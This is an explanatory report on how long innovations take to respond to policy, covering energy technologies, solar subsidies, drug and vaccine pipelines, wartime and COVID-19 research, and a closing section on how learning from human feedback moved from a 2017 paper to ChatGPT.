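New products usually sell in small numbers for years before sales grow rapidly. Researchers call this the formative phase, in which makers try out competing designs, users find faults, and suppliers and regulators adjust. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, found that it lasted 22 years on average for 16 energy technologies. For their main estimate, they counted from the first regular commercial sales to the point where 2.5 per cent of potential users had adopted the product.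 This period overlaps with the stages that Gross and colleagues measured, so the durations can't be added together.

The length ranges from four years for catalytic cracking in oil refineries to 85 for stationary steam engines. It also depends on the choice of end point. Bento and Wilson (2014) tried several indicators on the steam engine in an earlier report, *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*, including the year when costs fell fastest and the year when a tenth of all the engines ever built were in place. The resulting end dates ranged from 1727 to 1880. The average of 22 years is good evidence that the phase takes decades rather than years, but it doesn't show much more than that.

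Being a ready substitute shortened a technology's formative phase, while unit size and initial cost did not explain the differences in length. A ready substitute does an existing job without new infrastructure. A compact fluorescent bulb fits the old socket, whereas most industries could not use the steam engine until other inventions were available. *Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Anadon, 2018) tested this with a model of the chance that a formative phase ends in any given year. Whether a technology was a substitute affected that chance more than its price or how much of it was already in use.

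In the product histories in Gross and colleagues, products that replaced an existing one also tended to spread faster, taking a median of 27 years from invention to widespread use, against 35.5 for products that created a new market. LCD televisions took less than half as long as the cathode-ray sets they replaced. But the groups are tiny, and two of the four new-market products, the cash machine and the video recorder, were among the quicker ones.

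Bento and colleagues found that the formative phase was also long in countries that adopted a technology after the pioneers, with signs of acceleration only in the last regions to adopt. Later adopters can learn from the pioneers, but they still need people who can install and repair the equipment, and rules that fit it.

According to the 2014 report, governments can shorten the phase by supporting supply and demand at the same time. They can also push too hard. Bento and Wilson attribute the fast early growth of nuclear reactors to political pressure, which they say locked the industry into an inferior design. Wilson (2012) warns more generally against forcing a jump to large units before engineers have experimented with small ones. This limits how quickly governments can steer innovation, because a rushed programme skips the trials that would show which design to fund.

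### Solar power from 1954 to 2025

Solar power had the longest development stage of the 13 technologies. Physicists had known since the late 1870s that light produces a current in selenium, and in 1954 three scientists at Bell Laboratories built a practical silicon cell. A year later, Bell used a panel of these cells to power telephone lines in Georgia. But grid-connected solar power had no sizeable market until 1991, 37 years after Bell's silicon cell. The 1973 oil crisis set off the burst of solar patents that Popp recorded, but those patents did not lead to widespread use for decades.

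In 1991 the German government began to pay for solar installations. Its 1,000 Roofs programme covered 70 per cent of the cost and led to 2,100 installations by 1995, with a combined capacity of 5.3 megawatts. A separate law entitled producers of renewable electricity to 90 per cent of the normal electricity price, which was far too little to make solar panels profitable. The Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 replaced this with a price fixed for 20 years, which was several times higher for solar power. By 2009 Germany had 10.6 gigawatts of solar capacity, 2,000 times what the roofs programme had installed, and by 2015 it had 39.3 gigawatts.

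The timing suggests that the guaranteed price greatly sped up deployment, since it let owners profit from solar panels years before solar power could compete without help. Even so, solar took 18 years to go from market introduction to 20 per cent of peak capacity, the same as wind power in Denmark and no shorter than the median for all 13 technologies. Part of this lag comes from how it is measured, because a policy that prolongs growth can raise the peak and, with it, the 20 per cent threshold. If Germany had stopped building in 2009, the threshold would have been 2.1 gigawatts instead of 7.9, and solar would have crossed it sooner.

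The German subsidies came too late to affect the 37 years of development, and they did not quickly make solar power a large part of the world's electricity. Its share was nearly 9 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to the energy think tank Ember, 71 years after the silicon cell and 25 years after the German law. The 25 years are the more useful figure for a government that wants to know how long a strong deployment policy takes to work, because the German policy started with a working product.

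### Which delays software would escape

One cause of delay is that owners replace old power stations slowly, as with the ovens in the bakery example. Suppose that every power station in a country lasts 40 years and owners replace one-fortieth of them each year. Even if every replacement used the new technology, the technology would take eight years to reach 20 per cent of capacity and 20 years to reach half. Growing demand or early closures would shorten this. Software has no comparable stock to wear out, and a company can update a program for all its users within days.

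Manufacturing causes a second delay that software avoids. Firms have to build factories for solar cells or turbines, and usually make the units larger in steps. Wilson found that an industry's fastest growth can come up to 20 years after its units have grown in size. Software needs computers to run on, but making another copy costs almost nothing.

A third factor is permission to build. A solar farm needs a site, planning consent and a grid connection. Gas turbines in Britain are the clearest measured case of a legal delay. Manufacturers had sold large combined-cycle plants since 1970, but European rules restricted the use of natural gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. After the restriction ended and Britain opened its electricity market to competition, the technology took only five years to reach the 20 per cent mark. Software needs no building permit, but governments can restrict its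 use too.

These physical delays explain only part of the difference between power plants and consumer goods. Gross and colleagues found that the median power technology took 19 years to go from market introduction to widespread use, only four years longer than the median replacement product. The gap was larger before market introduction, which took 24 years for power technologies and ten for replacement products. Some of those 24 years went into building and testing large demonstration plants, which software developers don't have to do. But solar cells, which are small and easy to test, took the longest of all to reach the market, probably because they were too expensive for all but a few uses. None of the 13 technologies is a pure software product, so the study can't show how much time software would save.

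The lag from grant to paper is probably the one that applies best to software, because it consists largely of hiring people, doing the research and writing it up. It would still be somewhat shorter for AI, because Popp dated each article by its appearance in a journal, sometimes after other journals had rejected it, whereas AI researchers often post their papers online as soon as they have written them. His ten-year figures also mark the end of the effect, and a funder with a deadline three years away could still have used most of the extra wind research.

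## Drug and vaccine pipelines

The energy studies timed innovation at only a few points, such as the patent application or the journal article. Drug development can be timed at more points, because every new drug passes through the same stages and leaves a dated record at each one. In the preclinical stage, scientists test a candidate in the laboratory and on animals. Trials on people then run in three phases. Phase I checks that the drug is reasonably safe, often on healthy volunteers. Phase II tries it on about 200 patients, and phase III usually compares it with the standard treatment or a placebo in a larger group. The company then applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. Economists can count the candidates that enter each stage to see where a policy takes effect first.

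### Three policies that made vaccines more profitable

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein 2004) studied three US policies. A compensation fund introduced in 1986 protected the makers of standard childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, began to cover the full cost of flu vaccination. The government intended these policies to increase the use of existing vaccines, not to encourage new ones, but they also made it more worthwhile to develop improved versions.

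Vaccine research was growing anyway, so Finkelstein compared the affected diseases with 26 others for which companies had also tested vaccines. She repeated the comparison with narrower groups, such as diseases that experts considered technically promising, and the results were similar.

| Disease | Policy | New trials a year, 1983–86 | New trials a year, 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | CDC recommendation | 1.25 | 3.25 |
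| Influenza | Medicare coverage | 0 | 3 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | Compensation fund | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Whooping cough | Compensation fund | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Polio | Compensation fund | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Compensation fund | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of 26 comparison diseases | None | 0.09 | 0.6 |

After allowing for the general growth, Finkelstein found that the policies added 1.2 to 1.3 new trials a year for each affected disease. She calls this a 2.5-fold increase because the extra trials alone were about two and a half times the original average of 0.5 a year. In two cases, polio and measles-mumps-rubella, companies barely responded. The extra trials don't seem to have displaced work on other diseases, since trials for the comparison group kept growing as before.

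The rise came about a year after each policy began. People in the industry told Finkelstein that a new trial takes six to 18 months to organise, so this was roughly as fast as companies could respond. She counts from a policy's first full year, so the wait from the announcement was somewhat longer. After the CDC made its hepatitis B recommendation in July 1991, for example, companies started no trials of hepatitis B vaccines in 1992 and two in 1993.

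New vaccines took much longer to reach patients. The number of approvals didn't change in the first six years of a policy, then rose by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for each disease. This fits the usual seven to eight years between the start of a vaccine's trials and its approval. For flu, the wait was ten years. In 2003 the FDA approved a nasal spray, the first new flu vaccine since 1978, which Finkelstein credits to the Medicare policy. That claim is weaker than the rest because it extends her estimates beyond the years they cover.

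### Candidates on the shelf

Companies could respond within a year because they already had vaccines to test. They routinely shelve a project after animal tests if it doesn't look profitable, and a new policy can change that judgement. Almost all of the extra trials in the first three years came from companies that already sold a vaccine, and these companies are the most likely to have shelved projects. Most of the extra trials were for combination vaccines, which put several vaccines into one injection and usually require less new science than a vaccine against a single disease.

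The earlier version of the study, Finkelstein (2003), *Health Policy and Technological Change*, puts more weight on what the policies did not change. She detected no increase in preclinical testing or patent applications, even allowing for a ten-year lag. In her interpretation, the policies led companies to commercialise existing technology rather than look for fundamentally new vaccines. The full path from basic research to approval takes more than 15 years, and a company can't count on a policy lasting that long.

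The policies led to additional trials, rather than only bringing planned ones forward by a few years. If they had only changed the timing, the number of trials should have dropped later, but it stayed high until the data end in 1999. Many of these vaccines would probably not have been tested otherwise.

The evidence that early research did not respond is weaker than the evidence that trials did. Records of preclinical tests are incomplete, and vaccine researchers patent only a small share of their discoveries. Finkelstein's main estimate for company patents is an increase of 0.2 a year for each disease, compared with an average of 0.27. That would be a large effect, but the margin of error includes zero, and another statistical model gave negative estimates.

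A larger policy change produced a similar pattern. Medicare Part D, which Congress passed in 2003 and which took effect in 2006, gave older Americans insurance for prescription drugs. Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood studied its effect on the types of drug that Medicare patients use most. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that the number of drugs entering phase I was 26 per cent above the earlier trend in 2004–05, 33 per cent above in 2006–07 and 51 per cent above in 2008–10. The first increase came before the scheme had paid for any prescriptions, so companies must have acted on the announcement.

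Medicare Part D increased development of the least novel drugs first. *CBO's Simulation Model of New Drug Development* (Adams 2021) cites a study by David Dranove and colleagues, who found that Part D took many years to bring more of the most novel drugs into development. For the biomedical research that precedes drug development, *Market Size and Research* reports no effect of market size in the decade after Part D began, apart from limited signs among company scientists doing applied work.

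The quick response seems to have come from ideas that already existed, as in Popp's account of the energy patents that followed the 1973 oil crisis. The Part D and vaccine studies suggest that extra demand uses up the stock of existing ideas within a few years but takes much longer to generate new ones, if it does so at all.

### From public research money to a new drug

Public money usually goes to the early research that produces new candidates. Toole (2011), in *The Impact of Public Basic Research on Industrial Innovation*, compared new drugs in six areas of medicine with US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants to academic laboratories since 1955. For an average drug with a new active ingredient, he estimates that 17 to 24 years pass between the public investment and a company's application to the FDA.

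Trials account for less than half of that time on average. Popp gives nine years as the average time from the first human test to the application. Subtracting this from Toole's range leaves eight to 15 years between the grant and the first human test. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples, but it suggests that public research would take about a decade to produce new drugs even if trials took no time. AI tools for drug discovery might shorten part of the period before trials.

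Another study suggests a similar length for the early part. *Does Targeted, Disease-Specific Public Research Funding Influence Pharmaceutical Innovation?* (Blume-Kohout, 2012) uses records of NIH grants by disease from 1975 to 2006. Blume-Kohout found that a lasting 10 per cent increase in funding for a disease led to about 4.5 per cent more drugs for it entering phase I, after a lag of up to 12 years. Twelve years is the longest lag in her model, not the typical wait. As Popp notes, she could estimate the total effect but not how much of it came from each year's funding, so some of the extra drugs may have entered trials much earlier.

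Toole and Blume-Kohout measure the effect differently, so their estimates can't be compared directly. Toole finds that a 1 per cent increase in the stock of public research eventually leads to 1.8 per cent more new drugs, while Blume-Kohout's figures imply about 0.45 per cent more for each 1 per cent increase in funding. Toole's stock is research accumulated over many years, so a one-year budget increase of 1 per cent adds far less than 1 per cent to it. Blume-Kohout counts only drugs for the disease that received the money, although research on one disease often helps with another.

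But she found no evidence that more NIH money for a disease led to more of the later, phase III trials. This may be because phase III is expensive and companies pay for it only when they expect enough sales. Public grants therefore seem to slowly add candidates at the start of the pipeline, while better sales prospects quickly move existing candidates into trials. A government that wants new kinds of drugs on the market probably needs both grants and market incentives, and should expect to wait about as long as Toole estimated.

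### Why the effect of revenue builds up slowly

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises lawmakers on the effects of bills, has estimated how long a change in drug revenue takes to affect the supply of new drugs. In 2019 it analysed H.R. 3, a bill that would have cut worldwide revenue from new drugs by an estimated 19 per cent. The CBO used an elasticity that rose gradually to 0.5 over 18 years, so a lasting 10 per cent fall in revenue would eventually mean 5 per cent fewer new drugs. It expected the bill to lead to about eight fewer new drugs in the first decade and 30 fewer in the second.

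The CBO took the elasticity from published studies and used a model of the pipeline to estimate how it grows over time. Nobody had observed the 18 years directly. Adams describes an updated version of the model and applies it to a policy that cuts the expected returns of the most profitable fifth of drugs by 15 to 25 per cent. In the model, the number of new drugs falls by 0.5 per cent in the first decade, 5 per cent in the second and 8 per cent in the third.

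The effect grows because companies decide before each phase whether to continue, and a drug already in development has fewer decisions left. When the policy starts, it reduces the share of available candidates that companies take into phase I by 4 per cent, into phase II by 3 per cent and into phase III by 0.6 per cent. Companies give up more easily before phase I because most of the cost is still ahead. By phase III, few promising drugs are close enough to breaking even for the policy to change the decision.

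A drug already in phase III when the policy starts has passed all three decisions, so the policy doesn't stop it. For drugs in phase II, only the last decision remains, which cuts their number by 0.6 per cent. Drugs that have not yet entered trials face all three decisions, and the combined reduction is

$$1 - (0.96 \times 0.97 \times 0.994) \approx 7.4\%,$$

which is close to the 8 per cent that the CBO reports for the third decade. In the first decade, most of the drugs that reach the market were well into their trials when the policy began. The full effect appears only after drugs that faced the new incentives at every step have come through, which takes more than 20 years in the model.

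Even this may be too short, because the model takes the supply of candidates from preclinical research as given. If lower revenue also leads laboratories to start fewer projects, the effect would be larger and take longer to build up. The model also depends on guesses. For example, the CBO set the share of available candidates that enter phase I at 10 per cent mostly because this gave workable results.

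Companies can avoid much of the wait if they see a change in the market coming. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), used changes in the age and income of the US population to estimate the potential market for 33 categories of drugs between 1970 and 2000. They found that new drugs appeared at about the time the market grew. For drugs with new active ingredients, the size of the market five years ahead also had a strong effect. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, companies must have started work 10 to 20 years before the market grew. They could do so because an ageing population is easy to forecast. New subsidies are usually harder to forecast, so a government can't expect companies to start as early unless it announces a subsidy years ahead and they believe it.

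Their estimate that a 1 per cent larger potential market brings 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs is harder to accept. Filson and colleagues point out that actual sales rose by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the potential market, so the elasticity of new drugs with respect to sales is only 1 to 1.5. A later study by Pierre Dubois and colleagues used a similar method with worldwide sales and found an elasticity of only 0.23. For US revenue in the long run, Filson and colleagues consider anything from 0.25 to 1.5 reasonable.

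### Why companies avoid long trials

Higher revenue also steers companies towards drugs they can test quickly. A patent lasts 20 years from the application, and companies usually apply before trials begin, so each year of testing removes a year of protected sales. Suppose two drugs would each earn $100 million a year under patent, but one needs five years of trials and the other needs 15. The first has 15 years of protected sales and the second five. At the CBO's discount rate of 8.6 per cent a year, those sales are worth about $546 million today for the first drug and $114 million for the second, before subtracting research costs.

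In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied this problem in cancer research. A cancer trial that measures survival has to continue until enough patients have died, which takes much longer for an early cancer than for an advanced one. They found that companies invested less in drugs for patients whose trials would take longer. They name two possible causes, the fixed patent term and short-termism, meaning that companies care less about distant profits than society would want them to.

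This alone doesn't prove that trial length is the cause, because early cancers might also be harder to treat with drugs. Better evidence comes from cancers, including many leukaemias, in which researchers can use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival. Companies ran more trials and spent more on research where they could use such endpoints, other things being equal, according to Drug Discovery News. An accepted surrogate therefore shortens the research lag in two ways, because each trial ends sooner and companies are willing to start projects they would otherwise have avoided.

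But researchers must first show that the early measurement, or surrogate, predicts survival, and that takes time too. SciTechDaily reports that Williams recommends surrogates only where mainstream medicine already accepts them. For heart disease, researchers validated them through the Framingham Heart Study, which has run for decades. An existing surrogate can speed up research immediately, but developing a new one may take longer than the trials it is meant to replace.

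Budish and colleagues also consider targeted research subsidies and changes to patent design. Starting the patent when the drug reaches the market, for instance, would remove the penalty for long trials, although companies would still wait for their money. Williams notes that the public sector is more willing than companies to fund long projects.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of selected drugs, which makes it a test of how drug innovation responds to lower revenue. The first negotiated prices took effect in 2026. If Filson and colleagues' range is right, a 10 per cent cut in expected US revenue would eventually reduce drug innovation by 2.5 to 15 per cent.

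It is too early to check this against new drugs. Drugs take an average of nine years to get from the first human test to the FDA application, so a typical drug reaching that stage in 2026 entered trials around 2017, five years before the act. Trial starts could change much sooner. They rose within two years of the law that created Part D, and companies have no obvious reason to react more slowly to a loss than to a gain.

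A fall in the total number of trials after 2022 would still be poor evidence against the act. Filson and colleagues distrust studies that compare the whole industry's research before and after a change in revenue, because they can't show what would have happened without the change. Interest rates also rose sharply from 2022, which made long projects more expensive to finance. A better test, like Blume-Kohout and Sood's, would compare drugs that Medicare patients use heavily, such as those for Alzheimer's disease, with drugs they rarely use, such as contraceptives.

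Filson and colleagues cite a 2007 model by Thomas Abbott and John Vernon in which large price cuts reduce phase I starts disproportionately. In their model, the elasticity of phase I starts with respect to revenue is about 0.6 for price cuts of 10 to 25 per cent and about 1.4 for cuts of 40 to 50 per cent. An estimate based on the first drugs that Medicare selects may therefore be a bad guide to the effects of deeper cuts.

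Economists' models also differ on when the effect is largest. In the CBO's model, the effect on the number of drugs reaching the market starts small and grows for decades. In Filson's 2012 model, the effect on the number of research programmes is largest at first. If every country abolished price controls, companies in that model would nearly triple their research programmes, then settle at about 50 per cent above the old level as they anticipated more competition from each other's drugs. By the same logic, a revenue cut would reduce new research most in the early years. Both models can be right because they count different things. If they are, a steep early drop in trial starts could exaggerate the eventual loss of drugs.

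A small effect may be impossible to see for many years. In Adams's example, the policy eventually reduces the number of new drugs from 44 to 40 a year. But the number varies so much by chance that in some years there would be more new drugs with the policy than without it.

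## COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency research programmes

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went from its first trial to emergency authorisation in nine months, whereas a new vaccine normally takes seven to eight years to go from first trial to approval. Before 2020, developing a vaccine had taken ten years on average and never less than four, according to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*. Few people expected a COVID-19 vaccine to be developed much faster. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, recall a New York Times editorial of 30 April 2020 that warned a vaccine probably wouldn't come any time soon.

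The table counts days from 10 January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome. Some accounts start from 11 or 12 January.

| Date | Event | Days since genome |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and US government scientists settle the design of their vaccine | 3 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
| 23 April | First volunteer receives Oxford University's vaccine | 104 |
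| 15 May | US government announces Operation Warp Speed | 126 |
| 11 December | US authorises the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine for emergency use | 336 |
| 14 December | First US vaccinations outside a trial | 339 |
| 18 December | US authorises Moderna's vaccine for emergency use | 343 |
| 4 January 2021 | First use of Oxford's vaccine outside a trial | 360 |
| 29 July 2021 | Makers of Oxford's vaccine release the billionth dose | 566 |

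The Moderna dates up to March come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, and the Oxford dates from *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*. By the end of 2020, at least ten COVID-19 vaccines had some form of authorisation somewhere in the world, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*.

### Where the time savings came from

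An ordinary vaccine programme is slow partly because the company does one step at a time. If trials take two years and building a factory takes another two, a company that waits for the trial results before building needs four years before it can sell anything. Building during the trials would cut this to two years, but the company may end up with a factory it can't use if the vaccine fails.

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for speeding up COVID-19 vaccines, supported companies that overlapped stages of vaccine development. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, questioned the six companies whose vaccines the programme had publicly backed. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that every company with a phase III trial under way by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase I. One company said it spent three weeks reviewing phase II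 data before moving on, instead of its usual six months. All six still collected early safety and antibody results from a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands of people.

Companies also shortened the work before trials. At least half began phase I without completing certain animal studies. They ran these studies alongside the trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines built on the same platform, a general method of making vaccines in which only the virus-specific part changes. One company already had more than ten toxicology studies of its platform. Another skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and chose a dose that was likely to work, knowing that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

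The pandemic shortened the large vaccine trials because infections were common. Researchers can't tell whether a vaccine works until enough unvaccinated volunteers have fallen ill. Suppose they need 150 cases in a placebo group of 15,000. That takes one month if 1 per cent of the group falls ill each month, and 20 months if 0.05 per cent does. A funder can shorten the wait by recruiting more volunteers, but can't control how common the disease is.

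Regulators saved time too. Those in Britain and the European Union used rolling review, examining batches of data as companies produced them rather than waiting for a complete application. The FDA issued its emergency authorisations based on a median of two months' follow-up of volunteers, whereas a full licence typically requires at least six. It had some reason to think this was enough, because most side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. But it saved this time by accepting less evidence at first, with the rest to come while people were already receiving the vaccine.

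Building factories early shortened the deployment lag, because doses were ready when the FDA decided, but it did not bring the authorisations forward. *Disease X ver1.0* describes a plan of this kind that an Australian team drew up as early as March 2020 and called financially risky. Advance purchases reduced the risk. US contracts typically gave the government an option to buy doses at a set price if the vaccine succeeded. Agarwal and Gaule (2022) point out in *What Drives Innovation?* that these prices were below the market price, so the contracts can't have worked by promising unusually large profits.

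Manufacturing still fell behind. Operation Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million. One factory waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that normally shipped within a week.

Better preparation could have removed much of this delay. According to a model in *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing*, Oxford's vaccine could have reached a billion doses before the end of May 2020 if its makers had known in January what they learned later and if staffed factories had been on standby. But nobody knew in May whether the vaccine worked, so with manufacturing that fast, the trials would have limited how soon it could be used.

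### Research that was ready before the pandemic

Moderna and the government scientists could design a vaccine in days because most of the method already existed. Their vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike that the virus uses to enter cells. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a chemical change to RNA greatly reduces the immune system's reaction against it. RNA also breaks down quickly in the body, so it needs a protective carrier. Chemists had spent years developing tiny fat particles for this purpose, and the first RNA drug to use them won approval in 2018.

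The spike protein was a further problem, because it changes shape easily and antibodies against the wrong shape may not stop the virus. In the 2010s, researchers studying MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, found that two small alterations hold the spike in the right shape, and Moderna's vaccine uses both. Agarwal and Gaule also cite a study by Harris, who found that know-how from decades of work on an HIV vaccine was a critical foundation for the COVID-19 vaccines.

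The COVID-19 emergency shortened nearly all the work specific to the new virus, including the early stages. Moderna went from a vaccine design to the first volunteer in 63 days, a stage that normally takes years. The general research was already finished. Counted from 2005, the mRNA vaccines took 15 years, which is about the ordinary time from basic research to an approved vaccine. This total has led to the claim that the emergency shortened only the last stages, which is true of Operation Warp Speed but not of the response as a whole, since Moderna and Oxford had both started trials before the programme existed.

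The speed did not depend on mRNA. Oxford put a gene for the spike protein into a harmless virus, and the Chinese company Sinovac used killed coronavirus, a much older technique. Both reached a billion doses at about the same time as Pfizer. All three vaccines used methods that their makers already knew.

Many other teams were much slower in the same emergency. Agarwal and Gaule tracked 222 candidate vaccines, and only a quarter had entered human trials by the end of 2020. American and Chinese candidates were about two months faster than those from elsewhere, possibly because their governments supported early development. The comparison can't separate the effect of that support from the effects of other advantages the two countries' industries had.

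### How strongly researchers responded

The response lag almost disappeared during COVID-19. Finkelstein found that vaccine makers took about a year to start extra trials after a policy change. In April 2020, three months after scientists published the virus's genome, nearly half of all trials started worldwide were about COVID-19.

Agarwal and Gaule judged how unusual the research response to COVID-19 was by measuring how much research normally increases with market size. They compared 75 diseases, using deaths weighted by national income to measure market size and new clinical trials to measure research. The elasticity was 0.43, so a disease with twice the market gets only about 35 per cent more trials ($2^{0.43} \approx 1.35$). They estimated the market for COVID-19 by assuming that, without control measures, it would infect 70 per cent of the world's population and kill one in 200 of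 those infected. A disease with a market of that size would normally attract about 150 trials, but researchers started 1,433 for COVID-19 in 2020.

Under other assumptions about the death rate and the elasticity, the response was still at least four times the expected size, and as much as 26 times. The estimate leaves out the cost of lockdowns, which gave governments and scientists another reason to act but could not have increased a drug company's sales.

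Little of this effort came at the expense of other diseases. Agarwal and Gaule report that trials for other diseases fell by about 10 per cent in the middle of 2020 but by less than 2 per cent over the whole year, and that the total number of trials rose by 38 per cent. Universities, hospitals and other public bodies ran about 70 per cent of the COVID-19 trials, which suggests that profit was not the main motive. Only about 12 per cent of the COVID-19 trials had a sponsor with earlier experience of respiratory infections. In energy, by contrast, Dugoua and Gerarden found that inventors from other fields did not respond measurably to prices. Testing an existing drug on a new disease probably takes less retraining than inventing a better solar cell.

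However, the number of trials overstates the useful response. Gross and Sampat note that many teams tested the same drug, hydroxychloroquine, while trials competed for a limited number of patients. Progress may also be easier on a new disease, because nobody has used up the good ideas. Agarwal and Gaule could not test this, since their data contain no other new disease of comparable size.

### Penicillin in the Second World War

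Wartime penicillin is an earlier success of the same kind. According to Gross and Sampat's *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020), little of the basic work remained when the US effort began. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould produced a substance that stopped bacteria from growing, and a laboratory at Oxford purified it in 1939. But the Oxford scientists couldn't make enough to test on people, so one of them, Howard Florey, went to the United States for help in 1941.

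The Committee on Medical Research, part of the US wartime research agency, persuaded reluctant drug companies to take part. Merck and Pfizer, for example, worried the mould would contaminate their other products. The committee passed information between the companies and helped them obtain scarce equipment and exemptions from competition law. Penicillin production rose from 10 million units a month in 1941 to 40 million in 1942, which was enough for clinical tests.

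The same committee also organised an attempt to make penicillin chemically, without the mould. Vannevar Bush, who ran the agency, and others originally thought this was the better way to make large quantities. But chemists had to work out the structure of the molecule and then find a way to build it, and they did not succeed during the war. Synthetic penicillins reached the market in the 1950s. The malaria programme tested thousands of compounds, but its main discovery, chloroquine, also came too late for the war.

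The two penicillin programmes make a useful comparison because they involved the same drug, the same committee and the same war. Urgent work solved the production problem of growing more mould within a few years, but it did not solve the problem of synthesising the drug chemically in that time.

### The HIV vaccine

On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, according to the text of her statement, which a health official sent to colleagues (McGinnis, 1984). *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), an official note from the same day, predicted more firmly that a vaccine "should be ready" for clinical testing within two years.

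Human trials began in the United States in 1987, so the literal forecast was wrong by only about a year. But the vaccine failed, as did those that followed, and four decades after the announcement no regulator had approved one. Apple (2024) argues in *The Cause of Aids* that Heckler's hope was badly wrong. She later agreed, in remarks quoted by National History Day, and said that the two-year estimate had come from Robert Gallo, one of the virus's discoverers, and that nobody had known then how much trouble the way the virus replicates would cause.

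HIV mutates quickly, and the immune system almost never clears it, so researchers had few examples of natural immunity to imitate. Most people recover from COVID-19, which was early evidence that a vaccine could work. HIV vaccine trials are also slow, because only a small share of volunteers catch the virus in any year.

Heckler also said that day that a blood test for the virus existed and might be widely available within about six months. That forecast was more accurate than the one for the vaccine, as the FDA licensed the first test in March 1985, a little over ten months after her announcement. The test needed development and production, but the vaccine, despite the same emergency, depended on science that did not exist.

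### When an emergency shortens the lag

An emergency can greatly shorten a lag when people already have a method that works on a similar problem and much of the remaining time is spent waiting for money, permission or an earlier step to finish. The product also has to be quick to test. Somebody then has to make it and get it to users. This was easier for wartime inventions because the military was the main customer and could order its units to adopt them. The United States had more trouble distributing COVID-19 vaccines through 50 states and a fragmented health system.

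The atomic bomb is the main exception to the requirement that the basic science be finished first. Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and 1939, and the wartime agency paid universities to work out much of the basic physics. It also planned pilot plants for five ways of making bomb material before knowing whether any would work, and had abandoned two by 1943. The first test came in July 1945. An emergency can therefore speed up basic research too, but the bomb still took more than six years from the discovery of fission, even though physicists had seen from the start that a chain reaction might be possible.

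These conditions are hard to check in advance. Bush backed both routes to penicillin because he couldn't tell which would succeed, and the New York Times was too pessimistic about COVID-19 vaccines when two of the successful ones were already in trials. The science journalist Judith Randal expressed informed doubt about Heckler's optimistic estimate in MIT Technology Review at the time, but Heckler had taken it from one of the scientists who knew the virus best.

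## How soon AI safety work has responded to money and incidents

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend and to limit the damage when they don't. Nobody seems to have estimated a distributed lag for this field, because it is young and lacks anything like the patent and trial records that economists used for energy and medicine. The evidence is a few well-known cases with dates, which show how fast some responses have been. They are not enough to predict how fast the next one will be, because there is no control group to show what would have happened without the money or the incident.

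### Learning from human feedback

One safety technique went from first paper to mass product in about five and a half years. In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person picks the better of two attempts by an AI system. A second program, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to predict which attempts people will prefer, and the AI system then practises until the reward model scores its attempts highly. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip, a task that is hard to write a scoring rule for.

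OpenAI researchers tried the method on a language model in 2019. In 2020 they used it to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones. InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained with human feedback, became the default for the company's paying developers in January 2022. ChatGPT, a chatbot trained in much the same way, came out on 30 November 2022 and had about 100 million monthly users two months later, according to an estimate by the bank UBS.

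The research lag was therefore about four and a half years, and the deployment lag was about one year. The fastest of the 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues timed took five years to reach widespread use after entering the market.

Much of the research lag came from waiting for better language models, whose arrival safety researchers did not control. GPT-3 did not appear until mid-2020, and the improved version became the default 19 months later. The extra training used less than 2 per cent of the computing needed to train GPT-3. A safety technique can exist for years before there is a system worth using it on, and nobody can fully test it until then.

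Steering explains the beginning of this history better than the end. The 2017 researchers presented their work as a step towards safe AI, and OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations. But the work can't be credited to any particular grant. When the foundation Open Philanthropy announced $30 million for OpenAI in March 2017, most of the work must already have been done, because the paper came out less than three months later.

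Training with human feedback reached products quickly because it made them more valuable. GPT-3 tended to continue a customer's text instead of following the instruction in it, and human feedback largely fixed that. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, trained with this feedback, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. In 2021, Google researchers published another way to train models to follow instructions, which suggests that companies would have found some solution even if no one had worried about safety.

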